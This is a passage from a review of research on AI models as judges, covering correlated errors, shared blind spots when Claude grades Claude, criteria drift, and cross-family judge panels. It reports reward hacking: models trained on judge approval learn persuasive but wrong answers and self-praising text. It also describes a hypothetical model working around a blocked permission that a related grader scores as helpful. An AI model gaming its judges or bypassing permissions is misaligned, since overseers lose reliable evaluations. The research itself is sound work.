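Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Faulty answer keys might explain some of it. As models improve, questions with a wrong key make up a growing share of their apparent errors, and good models will agree on the correct answer, which the key marks as wrong.

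### Rubric judges that err in the same places

The models in both of these studies date from early 2025 or before. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, though Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors in 20 models' ratings of how well résumés matched job descriptions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides newer evidence from rubric grading. It compares five judges on 5,003 human-labelled pairs of an answer and a criterion. Three of the judges were ordinary language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text.

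Although the judges work very differently, they agreed with each other more than with the human labels on all seven datasets with graded scales. On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers, the average agreement between Jev and the three language models was 0.66, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Their average agreement with the human labels was 0.31.

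Rao and Callison-Burch then compared Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of these datasets with the language models' verdicts on the same 84 cases. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

Any equally strict judges would repeat some of each other's errors. If a judge gives a 3 to half of the essays that people rated 4 for grammar, it will repeat another judge's mistaken 3 about half the time. The researchers therefore calculated how often each language model gave the same wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and human label. These rates predict that the models would repeat 50.3% of the errors, but they repeated 96.0%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the expected figure was 47.9% and the observed figure was 86.5%. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

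The 96% applies only to the errors Jev was most confident about. Across all of its errors, the repetition rate was 19 to 34 percentage points higher than expected on six datasets and 9 points higher on the seventh.

Some of these verdicts may also not have been errors. Of Jev's 84 confident errors, 72 came from datasets with several human raters per case, and in 62 of those the raters disagreed with each other. A verdict that matches the minority of raters is still wrong by the label, but it may be reasonable.

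The wording of the rubrics could also cause shared errors. On a set of essays by language learners, people placed 36.3% of their ratings at levels 4 and 5, whereas neither Jev nor any of the language models placed more than 4.2% there. The human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' rubric didn't state. If so, rewriting the rubric could remove the shared error without changing the judges. Rao and Callison-Burch list this explanation alongside shared training and a reluctance to award top marks, but their data can't distinguish between them. The Decider has at least one known training link, because its released training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a sibling of Luna, to label synthetic examples.

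A second judge adds little if it is wrong in the same cases as the first. The researchers simulated a system in which a decision model keeps the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. This system can beat the language model alone only through cases that the decision model gets right and the language model would have got wrong. These cases were rare when Jev was the decision model. Even when the researchers picked the best confidence threshold in hindsight, putting Jev before one of the three cheaper language models gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Shared errors also reduce the number of effectively independent votes in a panel of judges.

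### Detecting shared errors without labels

These measurements all require labels, which developers often lack for the outputs they most want to check. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ask how much shared error can be proved without them. They study two models that judge the same list of claims, and define false agreement as the share of false claims that both models accept. If p₁ and p₂ are the models' false-positive rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

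false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.3. They would then both accept 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16, or 8.8%, of false claims. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the excess due to correlation. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would reduce this false agreement to 7.2%, whereas halving both error rates would reduce it to 3.7%. Making judges more accurate can therefore help more than making their errors less correlated.

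Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, partly with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations instead of its text. With one kind of probe, the average correlation fell from 0.36 for pairs within a family to 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them.

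The method for working without labels uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as a claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and a claim that it is larger. A model that accepts both contradicts itself and must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. The share of pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, is a lower bound on false agreement.

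Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10%, and the floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the models don't both contradict themselves and the floor doesn't count these errors.

The floor cannot detect a shared flip, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their verdicts are consistent, and two correct models would give the same verdicts if the other claim were the true one, so unlabelled verdicts cannot distinguish the two cases. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the floor is the highest lower bound available without further assumptions. The corresponding upper bound, the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim, is too loose to be of much use. For the models' text verdicts, its median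 was between 71% and 94%, depending on the dataset, while median false agreement was between 2% and 33%.

The raw floor captured 71–98% of the false agreement between text verdicts, partly because the models had a strong tendency to answer yes, which produces many contradictions. Correcting for this tendency lowered the range to 30–78%. On three of the four datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the floor could prove only 2–11%.

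The floor also becomes less informative as judges become more consistent. A high floor still proves there is a problem, but a judge that never contradicts itself has a floor of zero, however many errors it shares with the model it grades.

The method also needs claims that have a clear opposite, which are rare in grading open-ended answers. The nearest equivalent is to reverse the meaning of a criterion and check that the verdict changes, as Bagaria and colleagues did with their Qwen judge. The setting is also simpler than ordinary grading, because both models assess text that neither wrote. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more closely correlated when one model grades another's output.

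They also tried to find individual shared errors among the claims that two models had both accepted. They measured success by the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen shared error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true claim, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained on labelled examples of shared errors reached 82%. A method that ranked claims by how unconfident the probes were reached up to 77% without labels for shared errors, although fitting the probes had required labels. On unseen datasets, scores dropped to 64–66%. These methods might help a team decide which verdicts to check by hand, but they would miss too many shared errors to certify the rest.

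### Claude models as graders of Claude

All of these methods are hard to apply to safety assessments, because graders have to decide whether a model behaved acceptably over a long transcript and there is seldom an answer key. Anthropic publishes its assessments in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, and relies partly on Claude models for the grading. For the 2026 card on Claude Opus 4.8, the previous version, Opus 4.7, summarised training transcripts so that Anthropic could screen them for concerning behaviour. Opus 4.7 also scored how well its successor followed Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act.

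Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of its graders for self-preference. According to *Section 4b*, a third party's summary of part of the card, the test checks whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 showed a bias of under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

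These scores apply to particular graders and a particular label, so each new grader needs its own test. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whose November system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The wording of the label may also matter, since the judges in Chae and colleagues' experiment gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

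Even a bias of exactly zero would leave the main objection to same-family grading unanswered. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 come from the same developer and probably share much of their training, so they may make the same assumptions about what counts as acceptable behaviour. One way to write the grader's score is

score = deserved score + grader's misjudgement of the content + effect of the label

A test that changes only the stated author of a transcript measures only how much that label affects the grade. Suppose a transcript deserves a 3 because the model worked around a blocked permission to finish its task. If training has taught both the model and its grader that this is helpful initiative, the grader may give it an 8. It will give the same 8 whether or not it knows that Claude wrote the transcript, so the test will measure zero self-preference even though the grade is five points too high.

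The label test would also miss a preference for text that reads like Claude's, because the text stays the same when the label changes. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges favoured their own answers without being told who had written them.

The Opus 4.8 card acknowledges that scores from Opus 4.7 may carry over that model's biases, and treats the self-preference test as evidence that the effect is small. The test is reasonable evidence that the grader doesn't favour a model by name, but it reveals little about assumptions the two models share. A consistency check wouldn't rule out shared assumptions either. A grader whose standards allow the workaround will accept the claim that the behaviour was fine and reject the claim that it wasn't, so its answers will be consistent even if both are wrong.

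None of this shows that Anthropic's verdicts are wrong, or that an unrelated grader would do better. Under the formula for false agreement, a strong grader from the same family can let through fewer errors than a weak one from elsewhere. Suppose the evaluated model is wrong in 20% of cases. A related grader that is wrong in 10% of all cases, with an error correlation of 0.4, would be wrong together with the model in 6.8% of cases. An unrelated grader that is wrong in 25% of all cases, with a correlation of 0.2, would be wrong together with it in 8.5%. These rates are invented, and a developer would need to measure the real ones for safety grading. Outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested Opus 4.8, which provides some independent evidence, though on fewer scenarios than Anthropic used.

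A more direct test would give the graders transcripts with known faults, some that the evaluated model commits on its own and others, equally serious, that it normally avoids. If a Claude grader missed more of the faults that Claude commits than of the others, and an unrelated grader of similar ability did not, the difference would suggest a shared blind spot. The test would still cover only faults that the people preparing the transcripts could recognise.

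## Drift in what counts as good

A test with known faults depends on people having already settled what counts as a fault. In practice their standards change, partly because of the outputs they read. Change caused by the outputs being graded is called criteria drift. It affects automated judges because a judge calibrated on human labels or rubrics copies whatever standard people held at the time.

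Another kind of drift begins when developers use a judge's verdicts to train the next model. The judge can stay the same while the model learns to write whatever it accepts. A judge can also go out of date just because new models write differently, but training on its verdicts pushes the model toward outputs the judge wrongly accepts.

### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues coined the term "criteria drift". They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests grading criteria, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and picks the automated checks that best match those grades. The graded outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was asked to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets.

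Participants added criteria when they saw bad outputs of a kind they hadn't expected. They also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another was unsure whether to accept an entity that the model had taken from a hashtag, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant gave some outputs bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier grades, so consistent labels don't always reflect what the grader currently thinks.

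Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. They conclude that nobody can fully fix the criteria in advance. They also doubt that more time would have helped, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw.

The observation is convincing, but a study of nine people working for up to 40 minutes can't show that settling the criteria is impossible. Six of the nine also kept the task prompt the researchers had written, so some of what they learned may have been the task itself, which people grading their own product would already know.

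### Learning or habituation

Some revisions improve a standard. Adding a criterion against a danger that nobody had thought of until an output revealed it is learning, and someone who had never read that model's outputs could accept the reason for it. A grader has become habituated if it stops objecting to a flaw only because the flaw is familiar, or starts requiring a feature only because models usually include it.

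*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) reports changes that look like each of these. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs wrote criteria for a set of prompts, then revised them after reading three model-written answers to each prompt. One dietitian read an answer recommending diets they considered harmful, and added a criterion ruling out the paleo diet and carb cycling. This is a clear case of learning because the objection was based on knowledge of nutrition.

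Other new criteria described what the answers already did. One answer opened by stating that a product was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then added that answers should say "right away" whether a product is a good choice. The dietitians and teachers wrote no criteria about visual formatting before reading any answers, but afterwards the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 and the teachers 1.8. Headings and bullet points can help a reader, so this could also be learning, but it turns something chatbots usually do into a requirement. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are drift or overfitting. They can't tell from this study, because everyone within a field read the same answers.

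An experiment could separate learning from habituation by varying which outputs people read:

1. Graders write criteria from the task alone, then grade a fixed set of answers. Some of these contain a fault that model A often makes and model B rarely makes.
2. Half of the graders read outputs by A and half read outputs by B of similar quality. All of them then revise their criteria.
3. Everyone grades the fixed set again, mixed with new answers so that the old ones are harder to remember.

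Suppose both groups initially fail 60% of the answers that contain the fault. If both fail 40% of them after reading, the change doesn't depend on A's habits. If A's readers fail 40% and B's readers fail 58%, the 18-point difference comes from what they read.

That difference would suggest habituation but not prove it, because people who read A's outputs also saw the fault in more contexts and may have learned that it does little harm. The researchers could then show the revised criterion, with the reason for it, to people who had read neither model's outputs. Better still, they could measure an effect of the fault, such as how many readers misunderstand an answer that contains it.

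### Verdicts on outputs that did not change

Two studies have already used the third step, grading unchanged material again. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 scientists rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea that was the same in both rounds.

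The evidence for a shift in one direction is weak, despite the title. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a 0–10 scale (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The evidence that individual scientists were inconsistent is clearer. Their test–retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings.

Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned a model judge to the first ratings and had it select the AI-generated ideas for the second round. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. They conclude that the judge had fitted human standards that were only temporary. But the correction depends on one noisy pair of ratings per scientist, so it could have hidden a real gain.

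A much larger dataset does show a shift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, call a tie or say that both are bad. The researchers kept only votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024.

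For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and those who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes had no trend in 2024, so people rejected more answers without changing their minds about which model was better.

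As better models appeared, people seem to have expected more of the old ones rather than getting used to their flaws. Harder questions could explain part of the rise, since the vote records contain no prompt text, but it remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for language, type of content and difficulty labels. They also count closer scrutiny as a rising standard. The votes don't show whether voters learned to notice more errors or changed their expectations and came to mind the same errors more.

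A judge calibrated on 2023 labels to pass or fail single answers would therefore have been too lenient by the standards of 2024 voters. A judge that only picks the better of two answers would probably have been less affected. Researchers can also use unchanged reference answers to correct for the shift. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change in strictness from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which reduced the average upward trend for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

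### A model trained on its own verdicts

When models grade models, their agreement can hide a drift away from human judgment. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this meta-evaluation drift and warns that chains of model judges can amplify a preference, such as one for fluency over accuracy. The shortest such chain is a single model trained on its own verdicts.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran this loop with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

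1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model grades each answer without seeing the correct one, and accepts or rejects it.
3. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model towards the accepted answers.
4. The updated model goes through the loop once more.

Zhou told the model to answer in a fixed short format and switched off its extended reasoning. This deliberately kept accuracy low so that the judge would have many errors to catch or miss. A program then compared final answers with an answer key on 1,319 separate test questions. Neither the model nor the judge saw the results, so training could not exploit this check.

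The judge's pass rate, averaged over three runs, rose from 0.72 to 0.94 during training, while true accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. Most of the final gap between them existed before training, which widened it by about 0.23, from 0.51 to 0.74.

The trained model was also the judge, so it might only have become a more lenient grader. To check, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade wrong answers to a sample of 128 questions, from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers themselves had become more persuasive. The newly accepted answers were shorter and cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was faulty.

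In a control run, Zhou used the same training method but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The judge–truth gap changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training method.

The new errors also misled judges that had played no part in training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted, in the run where the effect was smallest:

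| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (same model) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |

Llama and Gemma are both unrelated to Qwen. The Llama judge's rate rose least, but the Gemma judge's rose by 15 points from a high starting level, so using a judge from a different family did not reliably limit the rise. Requiring judges from all three families to agree did not stop it either.

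### How large the gap can get

Subtracting the true pass rate from the earlier formula for a judge's reported rate gives the gap:

gap = FPR × (1 − accuracy) − FNR × accuracy

FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR is the share of right answers that it rejects. After training, the judge in the run shown in the table accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.5% of right ones. With accuracy at about 0.20, the gap is 0.906 × 0.80 − 0.035 × 0.20, or about 0.72.

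The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, because the false-positive rate can't exceed 1. This bound is true by arithmetic, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It becomes a testable prediction if it uses the model's accuracy before training, and it then holds only if training doesn't make the model less accurate. In the main experiment, starting accuracy was 0.21, so the limit was 0.79, and the gap came close to it.

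With step-by-step reasoning, starting accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. The larger gap therefore depends on using a small model that is usually wrong. Current frontier models make almost no mistakes on grade-school arithmetic, so a similar experiment on one of them would need much harder tasks.

Even small models didn't always show this inflation. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

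The inflation can also occur without suppressed reasoning. On programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B reasoned freely, wrote 16 programs for each problem, and used its own verdicts to select one. The gap was 0.59 for the selected programs, compared with 0.20 for a single program taken without selection, while the share that passed hidden software tests rose only from 27% to 29%. No training took place, so selecting outputs by a judge's approval was enough to produce the inflation.

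### Committing to an answer first

Zhou instructed Qwen3-4B, the judge, to solve each problem itself and to reject when unsure. This did not help much, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in the 128-question sample. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted a pass only if that answer matched the graded model's. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the graded model's answer throughout.

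A judge that has committed to its own answer can accept a wrong one only if it made the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when it worked independently, so an independent judge should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers, far below the observed 71.9%. Zhou concludes that seeing an answer anchored the judge, which then approved what looked plausible instead of solving the problem.

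The ordinary judge may also have had too few tokens to work through the problems. It had to return a structured verdict of at most 256 tokens, with the score before the explanation. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved each problem first had reasoning switched on and a budget of 2,048 tokens. Some of the improvement could therefore come from letting the judge do the calculation, as well as from making it commit to an answer before grading.

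A stricter version never showed the judge the model's answer. When it was used as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. It prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

Commit-first judging makes the judge an answer-matching judge, like the one described in the discussion of shared errors, with the same weaknesses. The mathematics experiment suited the method unusually well because the judge could solve nearly all the problems, while the trained model, limited to short answers, got about 20% right.

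Programming was a harder test. When judges selected the best of 16 programs, committing first reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 0.38 to 0.23. But it raised the gap for Qwen3-1.7B from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong.

The method can't be applied directly when there is no single right answer. Two good essays will differ almost everywhere, so evaluators can't tell how good an essay is from whether it matches the judge's own. If the judge passed essays that resembled its own, the method would introduce the preference that evaluators are trying to avoid.

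Zhou suggests that future judges might commit to a rubric or a set of software tests instead. That would keep the answer from influencing the criteria, but a rubric written by a related model could still leave out the same things as the evaluated model.

### A few known answers during training

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found that training a model on its own verdicts can work well for a while. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write out solutions to GSM8K problems. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used its log probability of answering yes as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the answer key.

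The other experiment's result probably differs from Zhou's because its base model could still become much better at solving the problems. In Zhou's set-up, even rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by only 0.03, so persuading the judge was almost the only way to gain reward.

With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators did not prevent the collapse. A model's starting accuracy therefore can't guarantee a small gap between the judge's scores and actual accuracy, since falling accuracy leaves more room for inflated scores.

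Rentschler and Roberts then showed the evaluator the correct answer for a small share of the training questions. Accuracy stayed stable when that share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

They suggest that the known answers anchor what the evaluator counts as correct. The reward formula may also explain why so few known answers were enough. Training compares each solution's reward with the average for six solutions to the same question. If the evaluator has come to approve almost everything and gives two solutions probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, their rewards differ by only 0.01. If the evaluator is given the correct answer, it might assign 0.01 to a wrong solution and 0.99 to a right one, a difference in reward of 4.6. One question with a known answer would then influence training more than 400 times as strongly as one without.

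The known answers came from the same set of problems as the rest, so the result doesn't show that a few mathematics answers would protect training on other tasks.

Larger models can exploit judges in the same way. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes how Qwen's developers trained models to predict what a computer system would return after an action, with a model judge scoring most of the predictions. The model being trained learned to add self-praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated".

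In response, the developers combined the judge's scores with rule-based checks at a ratio of nine to one, and had the judge require exact matches wherever the output was predictable. They report that training was stable with this mixture, but don't measure how much each change contributed.

### Convergence on one style

A judge can also narrow what a model writes without accepting anything plainly wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models on the verdicts of Qwen3 judges and rated the results with a larger reference judge. In one combination, a four-billion-parameter writer and a judge of the same size, 94% of the stories had the same opening line at the point in training when the reference judge rated them highest.

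This probably happened because the judge compared two stories at a time. An opening that wins one comparison can win them all, and a judge that is not given the whole collection cannot penalise repetition across it. A reader given a single story might find nothing wrong with it either.

The reference judge had learned from Reddit votes on human-written stories, which presumably did not repeat this opening thousands of times, so the high rating it gave is weak evidence that people would enjoy the collection. Judges that were more accurate on existing stories also did not always train better writers. In one experiment, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better-rated writer than a later version with 82.3%.

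Raychev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chung and colleagues as further evidence that training for preference wins can reduce stylistic variety. Raychev and colleagues' own 94% comes from a single training run, so it doesn't establish that style narrows from one generation of models to the next. That could happen if developers used the repetitive stories as training data or as examples of good writing for the next judge. To measure it, researchers would need to give successive released models the same prompts at the same sampling settings, then compare how much each model's answers resemble one another.

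## Judging by models from other families

The simplest way to make a judge less dependent on the model it grades is to choose one from another model family. Such a judge never grades its own text or a relative's, so neither self-preference nor family preference can raise the score. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers about three places higher than the other judges did. A benchmark that used only Claude and Gemini judges would not give Sol that advantage.

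Preference leakage is harder to remove because it can occur between models from different families. A judge from another family prevents it only if the evaluated model was not trained on outputs from that judge or related models.

Some errors are common to models from every family. In Zhou's self-training experiment, a panel that required judges from three families to agree still accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers. Using a judge from another family also doesn't fix a bad rubric. If a model from the evaluated model's family wrote the criteria, any judge that follows them will miss whatever they leave out.

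### Checking answers across families

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models check their own answers, answers by others in their family, and answers by other families, on nine sets of questions with known answers. They measured how much a checker helps when everything it rejects is thrown away:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

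In the earlier example of a developer who discards everything the judge rejects, the share of good answers rose from 50% to 75%. If that judge had passed 60% of the bad answers instead of 30%, the share would have risen to only 60%.

Across 21 chat and reasoning models, the gain from checking answers was smallest when a model checked its own, slightly larger when it checked those of another model in its family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. More capable models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but not from models in other families.

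Some of this would happen without favouritism. A capable model makes few mistakes, and they are hard to spot. If it is right 90% of the time, no checker can add more than ten points. When the same model checks other families, many of the answers come from weaker models with more obvious mistakes. Lu and colleagues offer another explanation for the small gains from self-checking. The Qwen3 models already reconsidered their work while solving in 96% of outputs, and the DeepSeek models in 73%, so a second check had few errors left to find. These results favour outside checkers, but the size of the advantage does not measure bias.

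### Single judges and panels

A single outside judge is the cheapest option and works well for tracking one developer's models. It is less suitable for comparing models from several developers, because the judge will usually be from the same family as one of them. The scores also directly reflect that judge's particular biases.

A panel can exclude any judge related to the model being graded. This matters even when the panel only serves as a reference, as in the rubric study where GPT-oss-120B's presence hid some of GPT-5's bias. But then different judges grade different models. Suppose three judges pass 60%, 70% and 80% of equally good answers, and each is related to one of three equally good models. The strictest judge's relative is graded only by the other two judges and scores 75% on average, while the most lenient judge's relative scores 65%. Evaluators can correct for this by measuring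 each judge's strictness on a common set of answers.

In a family-balanced panel, one judge from each family grades every model's answers, so all models have the same judges. Each judge may still favour models from its own family, but averaging over four judges divides that advantage by four. With the lifts that Awuni and colleagues measured, Gemma's answers would score 2.1 points higher than with only the three outside judges, and Llama's 0.9 points higher. A model from a fifth family would not get this advantage.

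Small changes to a panel can change its results. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge shared a family with one contestant, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from the balanced panel's. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family. They recommend that evaluators report such changes alongside the scores.

### The 2024 case for small judges

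A well-known early case for mixed panels came from Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. At the time, evaluators usually relied on GPT-4 alone. The researchers, at the AI company Cohere, replaced it with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, the judges had to decide whether an answer contained the information in a reference answer. The table shows their agreement with human annotators, as Cohen's kappa:

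| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single small judge | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three and cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4 Turbo. But most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4, not from combining judges. The panel was at most 0.014 better than its best member, and slightly worse on HotpotQA. GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions also depended on its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

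The panel did reduce the unevenness between evaluated models. On harder questions that required several searches, the differences between its scores and human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. The panel also graded its own members and models from the same families, so it reduced their self-preference without removing it. Verga and colleagues did not test mathematics or reasoning, and left open how to choose a panel's members.

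### The effective number of votes

A panel is more reliable than one judge only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has variance v, and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The average of n judges' errors then has variance

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The average of m independent judges would have variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

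m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. As the panel grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 a panel of any size counts as no more than two independent votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine judges from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two models each from OpenAI and Meta. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so

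m = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

More judges with the same correlation could never be worth more than about 2.6 votes.

All nine judges were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If judges with the same error rates had made their errors independently, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one pair. On about 29 of the 51 pairs, the judges chose the same wrong label, and on the other 22 they split between the two wrong labels. The panel was therefore unanimous on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong.

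Some of these failures are debatable, because 36 of the 51 came from the third of the sample on which people disagreed most. Hard questions can also lead judges to err on the same items even when they have nothing else in common. To measure this effect, Kohli drew ten labels at random from each pair's human annotators, and these were worth about 5.8 votes. How hard people find the questions therefore explains only part of the loss, though some questions may be hard for models in ways that human disagreement doesn't reveal.

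The number of effective votes describes how much averaging reduces error, not how accurate the panel is. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member. On two related tasks the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although finding the best member requires labels. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

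The problem persists with newer models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same three kinds of task. By the same formula, the whole panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. For 38 of 1,000 sentence pairs from Kohli's main source, all 32 judges were wrong.

### When another family helps more than another judge

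*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges at Amazon, made from seven models from different companies with three prompts each, to check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver". The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, which makes the 21 judges worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges that used the same model with different prompts, and 0.34 between judges from different model families.

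These two correlations are enough to compare ways of enlarging a panel. The table starts with one prompt per family and adds one judge:

| Starting panel | Effective votes | After adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel | After adding a new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 family | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.49 |
| 3 families | 1.79 | 1.89 | 1.98 |
| 7 families | 2.30 | 2.33 | 2.37 |

A new family always adds more, but most of the benefit comes from the first few. Accuracy at Amazon followed this pattern for small panels, where three families with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. For larger panels, extra prompts did about as well as extra families. Nine judges from three families averaged 93.7%, and seven judges from seven families reached 93.2%.

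The full panel reached 95.2%, three points above the best single judge, but its true lead is probably smaller. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the data generator's label without human review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it. This covered 89% of the products, and the panel is scored as right on all of them. A human audit suggests that about 2.4% of these accepted labels are wrong.

Kohli's figures are a better guide to choosing between related and unrelated models, because they include different models from the same company. The correlation was 0.437 for the two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and 0.435 for the two from Meta, slightly above the average of 0.389 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a correlation of 0.588 and were together worth 1.26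 votes, compared with 1.39 for the two OpenAI models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of 0.161 and were worth 1.72 votes.

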